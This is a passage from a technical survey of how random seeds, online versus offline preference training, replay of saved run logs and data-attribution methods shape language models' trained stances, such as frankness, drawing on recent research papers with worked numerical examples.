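In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to follow a group conversation, reason about it, and decide whether to speak or stay silent. They tested whether the model's decisions depended on the content of its reasoning by either cutting the reasoning off halfway or replacing it with neutral filler. Before training, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. This gap indicates that the content of the reasoning had some influence.

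After training with a reward for correct decisions, three seeds produced gaps of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant across the test items. A researcher who had trained only one model could have reported with apparent confidence that GRPO preserves this influence or that it reverses it, depending on the seed. Mendi and Bent also tried a reward with a bonus for decisions that depended on the reasoning, which gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages for the two rewards differ by 0.056, while runs with the first reward differ by up to 0.18.

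One possible reason for the spread is that few groups contributed to training. In the original configuration, all the samples received the same reward in about 15 out of 16 groups, and those groups led to no update. Over 150 steps with 16 prompts each, only about 150 groups changed the model, so a few lucky or unlucky samples could have had a large effect.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found much less variation when they trained models on programming contests. They compared a lenient reward, which checked programs only on small inputs, with stricter ones, and ran three versions with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was about half a percentage point or less for 32B models. For 7B models it was between 0.7 and 1 point, and the three versions ranked in the same order for every seed.

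The types of failure varied somewhat more than the success rate, but the reward still clearly affected them. On hard problems, the 32B models trained with the lenient reward ran out of time or memory 17.3% of the time (with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across seeds), compared with 8.7% (standard deviation 0.9) for those trained with the full set of tests. The two versions had almost identical overall success rates, 61.7% and 61.6%, so comparing scores alone would have missed this difference. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so that cannot explain their consistency.

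The two studies' results probably differ because of what their rewards covered. Zheng and colleagues measured success and efficiency, which their rewards directly affected. Mendi and Bent's first reward did not include depending on the reasoning, so that trait could drift. When they added a bonus for it, all three gaps were positive and closer together. Three runs per reward are too few to be sure, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of coin flips and consistent preferences.

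Chance also matters when the data are fixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times on the same Greek texts and changed only the seed, which set the order of the data and the initial values of the added parameters.

| Seed | Benchmark score | Answers not in the requested format | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
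| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

All three models learned to reason in Greek, but one often failed to follow the requested format. In another comparison, on logic questions with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown", changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that a model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. This resembles a change in a value, since one model gave a definite answer far less often than the other, and it did not involve self-sampling.

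Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with this much variation, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40.

Two studies of traits closer to values, both using supervised fine-tuning, found smaller variations. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs, though fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every run. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some cognitive biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averages over three seeds matched the fully fine-tuned model's biases well, so an underlying pattern remained despite the variation between seeds.

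### Evidence on stances

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured stances directly. They took US opinion survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained models on various mixtures of the two parties' answers. Their agreement score is 1 if a model always sides with the Democrats, 0 if it always sides with the Republicans, and 0.5 if it favours neither.

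The five training sequences tested all began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO or both. In every sequence, the score followed the mixture in the data. When the models answered without reasoning first, they took the more common side on questions covered in training more often than that side appeared in the data.

The study also shows that an established stance can survive further training. Liu and colleagues used SFT to create eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with scores from 0.00 to 0.99, then trained each one again. A second round of SFT largely erased the differences, and every version became neutral when the new data were between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the versions close to where they had started. With GRPO, some versions could not reach neutrality with any mixture of opinions.

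Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO receives a weaker signal when most of the sampled answers choose the same option. If a run drifted towards one option by chance, fewer groups of answers would contain both options, and the weaker signal could preserve the drift. SFT behaves more like the retraining in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, which makes different models converge.

Models trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the majority opinion in their data less than models trained in the reverse order. Developers choose the order, so it is better to treat it as part of the method than as chance.

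A model's history can also affect how firmly it holds a stance. Liu and colleagues tried to change the answers of models that leaned Republican after two stages of training. One intervention, applied while the models were answering, flipped 10% of answers from models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% from those that had already leaned Republican. A test of the models' opinions alone could miss this difference.

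No published study appears to have repeated an online DPO or RLHF run with several seeds and tracked a stance such as frankness in free-form answers. Three seeds, the usual number in studies of these methods, would often be too few. If a fifth of runs ended with one stance above 90%, as in Pólya's urn, a set of three runs would miss this outcome about half the time.

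## What happens when the comparisons from an online run are saved and reused?

Changing the seed of an online run also changes the comparisons it generates, so repeating a run tests the whole process at once. Saving the comparisons allows a narrower test. Suppose Team B keeps a run log, the ordered record of every prompt, sampled answer and judgement, and a new Team C trains on it without sampling its own answers. If the values of Team B's model come from the comparisons, Team C should end up with a similar model. Retraining on a saved log is usually called replay. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also treats replay as a way of assigning influence to individual training examples.

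### Two learners, one stream of data

Researchers ran this test on video games before running it on language models. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on 57 Atari games. The active network played and learned from the results, while the passive network learned from the same batches in the same order but made no moves during training. They called this tandem learning and took the idea from a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled its own movement learned to see properly.

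The two networks differed only in their random initial weights, yet the passive one usually played much worse. After 100 million steps, their top-ranked moves differed in more than 75% of situations, on average across the games.

The likely reason is that these networks estimate the future score of every move and play the one with the highest estimate. An active network that overrates a move will try it, score badly and lower its estimate. If the passive network overrates a move that the active one seldom plays, the shared data contain almost nothing to correct the mistake.

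The failure occurs even when both networks start with the same weights. In a variant called the forked tandem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network for a while and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. The copy began as a good player, with data from a policy identical to its own, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, repeated the tandem experiment with another optimiser and the forked one with other losses. The passive network still did much worse in most cases.

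The gap narrowed substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from games it had played itself, and disappeared when half of the data did.

These results don't apply directly to preference training. A move in an Atari game changes the situations that follow, and the networks either began with random weights or had no penalty for moving away from a good policy. A language model in preference training starts out competent, and the training usually penalizes it for moving away from the reference policy.

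### Replaying a preference run in order

Tang, Guo and colleagues brought the tandem experiment to language models in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, mentioned earlier for its point that an online algorithm is an offline algorithm applied to the data it generates. They used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the winner's log-probability over the loser's, relative to the reference policy:

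$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, but the IPO loss is lowest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. These experiments usually set $\beta = 0.1$, so IPO's target is $h = 5$, which multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 148.

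Tang and colleagues used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained it on human comparisons, then used it to relabel the comparisons in four public datasets, which covered Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The offline runs trained a policy directly on the relabelled comparisons. The online runs used the same comparisons to train a smaller preference model, which then scored the policy's new answers. The policies and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each. The 11B model was then used to evaluate each policy by comparing the policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline.

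Quality rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared runs at equal KL divergence from that point. Online training generally gave higher win rates than offline training at the same divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference in best win rate was smaller on the harmlessness and Chat Arena datasets.

The researchers then saved everything an online run had generated. A run of 4,000 updates with 32 comparisons each produces a log of 128,000 comparisons. In principle, training offline on this log, from the same starting model and in the same order, must reproduce the online run exactly. Each batch leads to the same update and so to the same next model, whose answers are already in the log.

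The experiment matched the theory almost exactly. Training statistics such as the loss stayed within about 0.1% of the original run's for most of training. The difference grew slowly and was visible in the loss by the end, but the two final policies had similar win rates. Tang and colleagues suspect that tiny numerical variations in the hardware caused the difference, and think the pull towards the reference policy kept it from growing further.

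The replay was much more sensitive to changes in the data. If one or two batches were missing (at most 0.05% of the log), or the same text had been split into different tokens, the learning curves diverged drastically. This supports the idea that small events can alter the course of a run, although learning curves can diverge without much change in the quality or values of the final model.

### Shuffling the log

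Tang and colleagues also trained on the same 128,000 comparisons in random order. The prompts, answers and judgements were unchanged, so any loss of quality had to come from the order. Even after they tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$, the results were little better than those of ordinary offline training. On Chat Arena, though, the results came much closer to those of the online run.

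Coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation for the online advantage in these experiments, because the shuffled log contains every answer that the online run explored. But shuffling removes the match between each comparison and the model that trains on it. In an ordered log, a model that has just begun to give frank advice about the friend's novel trains on its own first frank answers. In a shuffled log, the starting model may train on a comparison of two very frank answers from update 3,500, and the nearly finished model on a comparison of two vague ones from update 10.

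If a model could give only frank or vague answers, the order of the comparisons would matter little, because a consistent judge sets the same target for a frank-versus-vague pair whenever it appears. A real model can give many other answers, and IPO, like DPO, can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, which moves probability to text that nobody has judged. An update on two answers the model currently writes at least changes its behaviour, but if it would almost never write either one, it can learn to rank them without writing any better.

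Other measurements fit this account. Policies trained offline ranked about 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked only about 50% or less correctly but wrote better answers. The preferred answers in the stored pairs also became less probable during training in all types of run, most steeply in the offline runs.

The harm from shuffling depended on the loss and the model size, however. When Tang and colleagues tried a loss that trains the policy only to imitate the winner of each pair, the shuffled log gave about the same results as online training. As policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, much of the gap between the shuffled log and online training closed on two of the three tasks in that comparison. Order may therefore matter less for large models than the main experiment suggests.

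Quality stayed level as the degree of shuffling increased, then dropped significantly. Recent papers on stale answers find a similar tolerance but disagree about how far it extends. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base gave essentially the same accuracy with up to 64 updates between refreshes of the model's answers, but worse accuracy with 128. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), which used Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. The number of updates is probably a poor measure of staleness, since a model can change much more in 16 large updates than in 64 small ones. Unlike shuffling, a delay also never trains a model on answers from later versions of itself.

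### Comparisons from the finished policy

One objection to the shuffling experiment is that some of the worst answers come last. A weak policy produced the early part of the log, and training on those answers near the end might undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore sampled two new answers per prompt from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate. They used the 11B model to label the better answer in each pair, then trained a new policy on these pairs from the original starting point.

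The model trained on the saved comparisons was only slightly better than the starting model, even after 20,000 updates. According to standard theory, the new policy should improve on the one that generated the data, but the theory assumes the data include every possible answer.

The scarcity of mixed pairs late in a run suggests another reason. If the finished policy is nearly always frank, most of these comparisons are between two frank responses, so they contain no evidence that frankness beats vagueness. The online run got that evidence from earlier pairs, before the policy became so consistently frank.

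Contrast between the paired answers wasn't enough, though. Tang and colleagues built another dataset by pairing answers from update 800 with answers from update 4,000. The paired answers presumably differed a good deal in quality, but this dataset also worked poorly. Pairing the starting model's answers with those from update 800 worked better, even though the answers in that dataset were worse on average. Apparently, at least one answer in each pair had to be something the starting model might have written.

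### Do newer models give the same result?

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the closest repetition on current models in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. They saved all 4,096 answers from each of the run's 1,000 updates. A checker marked each answer right or wrong, so the log contained scored answers instead of preference pairs.

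When the original updates were replayed in order from the same starting model, accuracy on the set of 500 mathematics problems rose at first but had dropped almost to zero by update 100. When importance weights, capped at 2, were used to correct for the mismatch, accuracy followed that of the online run until about update 600 and then fell sharply.

Sheng and colleagues trace the collapse to the baseline that methods like GRPO subtract from the reward. Let $\pi_t$ be the model that wrote a batch, $\pi_t^{+}$ its distribution over correct answers only, and $\hat\pi$ the model in the replay. For a given prompt, the average update pushes $\hat\pi$ to increase a positive multiple of

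$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t^{+} \,\|\, \hat\pi\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat\pi\big)$$

The first term moves the replayed model towards the correct answers. The second comes from the baseline and pushes it away from the model that generated the batch. This push is zero when the two models are identical, but once numerical noise separates them, each push widens the gap and makes the next one stronger. According to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this drift depends only on the average reward, not on which answers succeeded. The paper's proposed correction slowed the drift in Sheng and colleagues' tests, but the replayed model still eventually fell behind.

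IPO has no such baseline, and its loss pulls each pair back towards a fixed target, which may be why Tang and colleagues' replay tolerated the same kind of noise. In theory, replaying the log of an online run is equivalent to the run itself for both algorithms, but only the IPO replay was stable enough to show this.

Imitation worked far better. Sheng and colleagues discarded the rewards and trained the starting model to imitate every saved answer, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. Averaged over the run, its scores on four benchmarks differed from the online model's by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. One benchmark used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. When the log came from a run trained on these puzzles, the replayed model's accuracy rose with the online model's from 2% to about 70%. Imitation also reproduced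 the final results of runs with GRPO and another algorithm. It is stable because it pulls the replayed model towards the model that wrote each batch, so errors shrink instead of growing. In earlier Atari experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, the gap also narrowed greatly when the passive network copied the active network's outputs.

The order of the batches mattered here too. In the original order, the imitating model matched the online run. In random order, it levelled off below the online run. In reverse order, its accuracy on the 500 problems rose from 57% to 70%, nearly the online model's final score, within 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest batches.

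A stance could follow the same pattern. Suppose the share of frank answers rises steadily from 10% to 90% over 1,000 batches, and each update moves the imitating model a tenth of the way toward the current batch's share. With the same answers, the model ends up frank 89% of the time if it trains on the batches in their original order, 11% in reverse order, and roughly 50% in random order.

Most of the log may be unnecessary, because recent batches dominate. Sheng and colleagues trained the starting model on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the saved answers, and came within one percentage point of the online model on two mathematics benchmarks and the logic puzzles. A much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to get that close.

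This result seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' result with the finished policy, possibly because the two experiments used the late answers differently. Imitating a frank answer makes frankness more likely, whatever the alternatives, whereas comparing two frank answers mainly teaches the model what distinguishes them. The studies also differ in task, model and age, so this explanation needs a direct test that applies both losses to the same late answers.

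### Is a run log a dataset like any other?

Team C could treat Team B's log as an ordinary preference dataset. Team C has a starting model, a loss and the file, and if it replays the run exactly, it gets Team B's model, including any values that nobody measured. It doesn't need to know anything about the judge, the judge's guidelines or the random seed, because their effects are already in the recorded answers and judgements.

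But nobody could have written the log before the run, and another seed would have produced a different one. So even if we call the log "the data", we still have to look at the process that created it to explain where the values came from.

Counting how often frank answers won is also a weaker audit of a run log than of a collection such as HH-RLHF. Tang and colleagues got clearly different policies from the ordered and shuffled logs, even though the counts would be identical. An audit would need to include when each comparison arrived and how likely its answers were under the model at that point.

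Labels alone can also mislead because a log still reflects a judge's influence after the judge's verdicts are removed. Sheng and colleagues deleted every reward and still recovered the online results, because earlier rewards had already shaped the later answers.

Researchers disagree about what the new comparisons add. Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling is fundamentally important. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that if the judge learned from the stored comparisons, its verdicts on new answers contain no new information about what people prefer. Yet in the paper's own experiments on Reddit summaries, online DPO did better than offline DPO with the same starting model, original comparisons and settings. The paper suggests that this happens because a judge is often easier to learn than a good policy, so training a judge first narrows the search to policies that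 are best under some fairly simple judge. If so, a run log mostly records how the judge generalizes from old answers to new ones. The log could then favor soothing answers even if the original raters had never compared answers of that kind.

Whether a model needs comparisons it generated itself may also depend on the training method. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions, and the models trained online had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the models trained offline. They then changed the offline method by regularly replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and limiting the influence of tokens whose probability had changed too much. The gap disappeared, even though the offline data was the same. This worked only if the starting model already gave the stored answers fairly high probability. Similarly,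 Tang and colleagues' offline runs did better when one answer in each pair came from the starting model.

Training on a run's log can even transfer the run's gains to a different model. Sheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on answers saved from the 1.7B model's run. On two mathematics benchmarks, it did about as well as when it learned from new answers by the finished 1.7B model.

All these studies measured win rates, game scores or accuracy, and none tracked a value such as frankness. Replaying a log exactly reproduces the model's parameters and therefore its values, but training on a shuffled or imitated log may not.

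## Can the influence of one self-generated comparison be measured?

Replaying a run log tests the combined effect of all its comparisons, but not the effect of any single one. Suppose Team B's model has become frank about bad novels, and a developer suspects that the cause was an early comparison in which a frank answer happened to beat a vague one. The developer could try to measure how much that comparison contributed to the finished model, which is called data attribution. However, standard attribution methods assume a fixed dataset, and an online run generates its data during training.

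### Leaving one example out

The plainest method is to train the model again without the example. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training recipe produces from dataset $D$, and let $f$ measure something about the model, such as how often it is frank. The influence of example $z$ is then

$$f\big(A(D)\big) - f\big(A(D \setminus \{z\})\big)$$

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once per example, so most methods estimate this difference. Influence functions assume that training found the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples, then calculate how far that minimum would move if example $z$ lost its weight:

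$$f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-z}) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. TracIn, a method that needs less computation, estimates how much the example changed $f$ in each update that used it, then adds up the estimates.

All of these calculations hold the other examples fixed. This is correct for a fixed dataset, because deleting comparison 500 doesn't change comparison 501.

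Attribution can work well under these conditions. During DPO, the open model OLMo 2 7B began complying with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranked the 378,000 training comparisons by how closely the difference in the model's internal activations between the winning and losing responses matched this change in behaviour. Retraining without the top 30,000 comparisons cut harmful responses by 63%, while retraining with the winner and loser swapped in those comparisons cut them by 78%.

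Broader traits are harder to trace. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and looked for the ones that caused traits such as a liberal lean or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most traits, with refusal the clear exception, removing the 10% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest had no more effect than removing 10% at random. Training on coding problems alone also produced a liberal lean, which suggests that the trait was already present in the model and almost any assistant-style data would bring it out. If thousands of examples can each bring out the same trait, removing one has almost no effect, so a near-zero influence for one example doesn't show that the data as a whole had no effect.

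### Replay and recollection

In an online run, removing an early comparison changes the model that generates the later ones. Amit Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* distinguishes two ways to handle this: replay, which trains the altered model on the later data exactly as the original run recorded it, and recollection, which has the altered model generate new data for the later steps.

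Either way, removing a comparison means giving it a weight of zero, so it stays in the record but the model doesn't learn from it. Rege also attributes influence to each occurrence of a comparison rather than to its text, because the same two answers can have quite different effects at update 10 and at update 3,500.

Two rounds are enough to show the difference. Suppose a model is frank 20% of the time, the judge always prefers frankness, and each mixed pair adds 0.3 to the share of frank answers. Round 1 happens to produce a mixed pair, which raises the share to 0.5. At any share $p$, the chance that the next pair is mixed is $2p(1-p)$.

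| | Share after round 1 | Chance that round 2 is mixed | Expected share after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Round 1 removed, replay | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Round 1 removed, recollection | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.296 |

Replay keeps the 0.5 because it uses round 2 as the original model generated it. It therefore measures round 1's influence as $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, the size of the update alone. Recollection gives $0.65 - 0.296 = 0.354$. The result is 0.054 higher because round 1 made another mixed pair 18 percentage points more likely, and each mixed pair adds 0.3.

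Both figures are correct, but they have different uses. A developer who wants to delete a comparison from a saved log and retrain on the rest needs the replay figure, while the recollection figure is for someone asking whether the model would have become frank without that comparison. The two agree when the dataset is fixed, because the model then has no effect on later data.

### How large can the difference be?

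Rege proves a general version of this sum. Let $h$ be the history up to and including round $t$, let $c$ be a possible continuation of the run, and let $F(h,c)$ be the measurement on the final model after that history and continuation. If round $t$ gains a little weight, the expected final measurement changes at the rate

$$I_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}\big[I_{\text{replay}}\big] + \sum_{c} \dot{Q}(c \mid h)\, F(h,c)$$

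The average is over the continuations the original run could have had. $\dot{Q}(c \mid h)$ is the rate at which the probability of continuation $c$ changes as the weight grows. The effect of full removal splits in the same way, and in the two-round example the parts are 0.30 and 0.054.

The correction can also be negative. If the model starts out frank half the time and each mixed pair raises that probability by 0.2, a mixed pair in round 1 raises it to 0.7. Mixed pairs are rarer at 0.7 than at 0.5, so the influence of round 1 is 0.184 when measured by recollection, compared with 0.2 by replay.

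Over many rounds the correction can far exceed the replay term. Suppose each mixed pair adds the same tiny amount to the share of frank answers, $p$, and the run lasts until $p$ has risen from 2% to 50%. The share then follows an S-shaped curve, and the size of a small early lead is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Under recollection, an early mixed pair's influence is $0.25/0.0196$, or about 13, times its own update, while under replay it is the update alone. If the run continues until $p$ reaches 98%, the two methods give the same influence again, because the model would have become frank anyway, slightly later. The credit due to an early comparison therefore depends on when the result is measured.

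### Can replay get the direction wrong?

Rege also proves that the two measures can have opposite signs. The proof uses a bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of a few options and sees a reward only for the option it picked. In the terms used here, the learner gives either a frank or a vague answer and earns a reward $R$ of 0 or 1. If $p$ is its current probability of answering frankly, a frank answer raises the log-odds of frankness by $\eta R/p$, and a vague one lowers them by $\eta R/(1-p)$. Dividing by the probability makes the steps larger for rarer answers.

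The learner starts out giving frank answers a quarter of the time. In round 1 it gives a frank answer and earns a reward, and a step size of $(\log 3)/4$ raises its probability of answering frankly to exactly one half. In round 2, frank answers always earn a reward, vague ones nearly always do, and the step size is greater than 1. The proof allows a range of values for this round, and the expected results below use a step size of 1.5 and a reward for 99% of vague answers.

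| | Expected final probability of frankness |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 50.2% |
| Round 1 removed, replay | 51.9% |
| Round 1 removed, recollection | 28.2% |

Round 1 reduced frankness by 1.7 percentage points when measured by replay but increased it by 22 points when measured by recollection. Steps in round 2 are so large that the learner ends about 95% frank after a rewarded frank answer and 5% frank after a rewarded vague one. The outcome therefore depends mostly on which answer the learner gives in round 2, and round 1 doubled the chance of a frank one. Replay holds that answer fixed, so it captures only a side effect of the update rule. Without round 1, a frank answer in round 2 would have been less likely, so it would have led to a larger step.

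The paper's main text gives an explanation of the reversal that doesn't fit its proof. In that explanation, the learner picks the worse option, gets no reward and so shifts towards the better one. But under the paper's update rule, a reward of zero makes the whole update zero, so the learner doesn't change. The proof instead starts with the learner picking the better option and getting a reward.

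### Do small steps solve the problem?

No sensible training run moves a policy from 50% to 95% in one update. Rege shows that with small steps the gap between the two measures closes. For a constant learning rate $\eta$, small enough to keep updates stable, and a probability of frankness that stays between $c$ and $1-c$, the gap in the final probability is at most

$$\frac{(T-t)^2\,\eta^2}{16\,c^3}$$

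where $T-t$ is the number of rounds after the one in question. Halving the learning rate cuts this limit to a quarter. The influence of a single round falls by only about half, so replay becomes relatively more accurate.

That holds for a fixed number of rounds, but developers who lower the learning rate usually train for longer. With half the learning rate and twice as many rounds, the limit returns to its original value, while each round's influence is only about half as large. In the rise from 2% to 50%, for example, smaller steps require correspondingly more rounds, so an early mixed pair's influence is about 13 times as large when measured by recollection as by replay, however small the steps are. A small learning rate therefore justifies replay over a short stretch of training, but not necessarily over a whole run.

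### What can a log settle?

In general, a developer with a log can't calculate the recollection figure without running something again. Rege imagines someone who knows the probability of every continuation the original run could have had, and the result of replaying each of them with any weight on the comparison in question. Even this person can't always work out the influence under recollection.

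The proof constructs a family of two-round runs that differ only in a number $\gamma$, which can't be inferred from any log of the original run. The update in round 1 sets a hidden number $\theta$ to 0 if the round counts in full and to $-1$ if it has no weight. Round 2 then produces a 1 with probability $\sigma(\gamma\theta)$ and a 0 otherwise, and this outcome is the final measurement. In the original run $\theta$ is 0, so the chance of a 1 is 50% whatever the value of $\gamma$. Replay always ends with the recorded outcome, so it gives round 1 no influence. But if round 1 is given no weight and the learner generates round 2 afresh, the chance of a 1 falls to 2% when $\gamma = 4$ and rises to 98% when $\gamma = -4$.

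Something similar could happen in preference training if people react to the model in ways that the log doesn't record. Developers might test each checkpoint privately and choose the next prompts to target its weaknesses. The log would contain the prompts they chose, but not the ones they would have chosen for a different model.

Logs are sufficient under stricter conditions:

- The model affects later data only through its own answers. Prompts and judgements may depend on earlier entries in the log, but not on the model in any other way.
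- The developer knows the update rule and the probability that the model gives to each answer, and can calculate the final measurement.
- Every continuation that could occur after the change could also have occurred in the original run. This is the overlap condition.

The unknown probabilities of prompts and judgements then cancel, and the developer can reweight each original continuation by

$$\Lambda = \prod_{s>t} \frac{\pi_{\text{altered},\,s}(y_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original},\,s}(y_s \mid x_s)}$$

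where $y_s$ stands for the answers sampled in round $s$. In the two-round example, a mixed pair in round 2 gets an average weight of $0.32/0.5 = 0.64$ and an unmixed one gets $0.68/0.5 = 1.36$. With round 1 removed, replay ends at 0.5 after a mixed pair and at 0.2 after an unmixed one. Since each happens half the time in the original run, the weighted average is

$$0.5 \times 0.64 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 1.36 \times 0.2 \;=\; 0.296$$

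This is the recollection figure, calculated without generating any new data.

Team B's run could meet all of these conditions, since its prompts and judge are fixed and its developers can calculate every probability, although software that never samples the least likely tokens could break the overlap condition. But the theorem also assumes that the developer knows how often each continuation occurs, and Team B has only one log. Even repeating the run many times might not be enough, because $\Lambda$ multiplies a ratio for every later answer. Suppose 20,000 answers follow the comparison and removing it typically changes each one's probability by 1%, independently. The weights would then vary so much that the effective number of runs would be only about a seventh of the actual number. With changes of 3%, it would be about one for every 66 million runs.

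### Attribution within one round

Practical methods avoid this problem by looking only a short way ahead. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, confine attribution to a single round of PPO. In each round the policy generates a batch of data and then makes several updates on it. The batch doesn't change during those updates, so ordinary attribution applies. Hu and colleagues adapt TracIn and score record $z_i$ by

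$$I_i = \sum_{j} \big\langle \nabla f(\theta_j),\; \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i) \big\rangle$$

The sum covers the updates in the round that used the record. $\mathcal{L}$ is the PPO objective, which training increases, so a positive score means the record pushed $f$ up. If $f$ is the log-probability of a particular frank reply, the score for each answer in the batch estimates how much that answer made the reply more likely during the round.

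In most of the experiments, $f$ is the expected reward. In a simple navigation game, the most harmful records tended to have badly estimated advantages, often with the wrong sign, so training reinforced poor moves or discouraged good ones. Hu and colleagues then filtered out harmful records in every round before updating the policy. With this filtering, training needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match standard PPO across several games and control tasks.

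They also trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open language model, to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half the answers, and training beat the standard method in less than half as many rounds. Each round was also faster, so total running time fell by roughly a factor of four. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies the same general approach to PPO training of language models and reports greater efficiency than standard PPO.

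These results show that the scores are useful for choosing data, but not how the whole run would have changed without a particular answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted that way.

Rege offers one way to define short windows precisely. The altered model generates its own data for the next $L$ rounds, then trains on the original model's data for the rest. Setting $L = 0$ gives replay, and setting it to all the remaining rounds gives recollection. The error from a small $L$ depends on how strongly the change persists in the parameters, how much it alters later answers, and how much those answers affect the result.

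### Following influence across rounds

A training example can look harmful in its own round and still help later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found such cases in LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Some moves that steadied the lander reduced expected reward in the short term but improved the policy several rounds later.

They define influence as the effect of removing one occurrence and drawing all later data from the altered policy, much as in recollection. To estimate it without retraining, they track how a tiny change in the example's weight shifts the parameters. If $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ is that shift after update $j$ of a later round $t$, then

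$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\, \Delta_t^{(0)}$$

The matrix $A$ represents the optimisation effect, which carries the shift forward through training on given data. The matrix $B$ adds the sampling effect, since a policy that starts the round with different parameters also generates different data. Without $B$, the calculation estimates replay.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on two simulated robots. They removed groups of training examples, retrained with fresh data, and measured how well each method predicted the resulting changes. A score of 1 would mean the method ranked the changes perfectly.

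| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. The paper also proves that the effect stays relatively small if the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds and certain other conditions hold. It concludes that the optimisation effect alone is often a good approximation, but does not determine when the sampling effect might be larger.

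The experiment covered only two rounds of training, so altered answers had just one round to have an effect. Feedback like that in the frankness example would be almost undetectable over so short a time. If a mixed pair adds 0.001 to a share of 0.2, instead of 0.3, the sampling effect after one more round is only about 0.1% of the total influence. Over a long run, the same feedback could still multiply an early comparison's influence by 13. Even the better method also predicted the results of removal quite poorly, with scores around 0.2.

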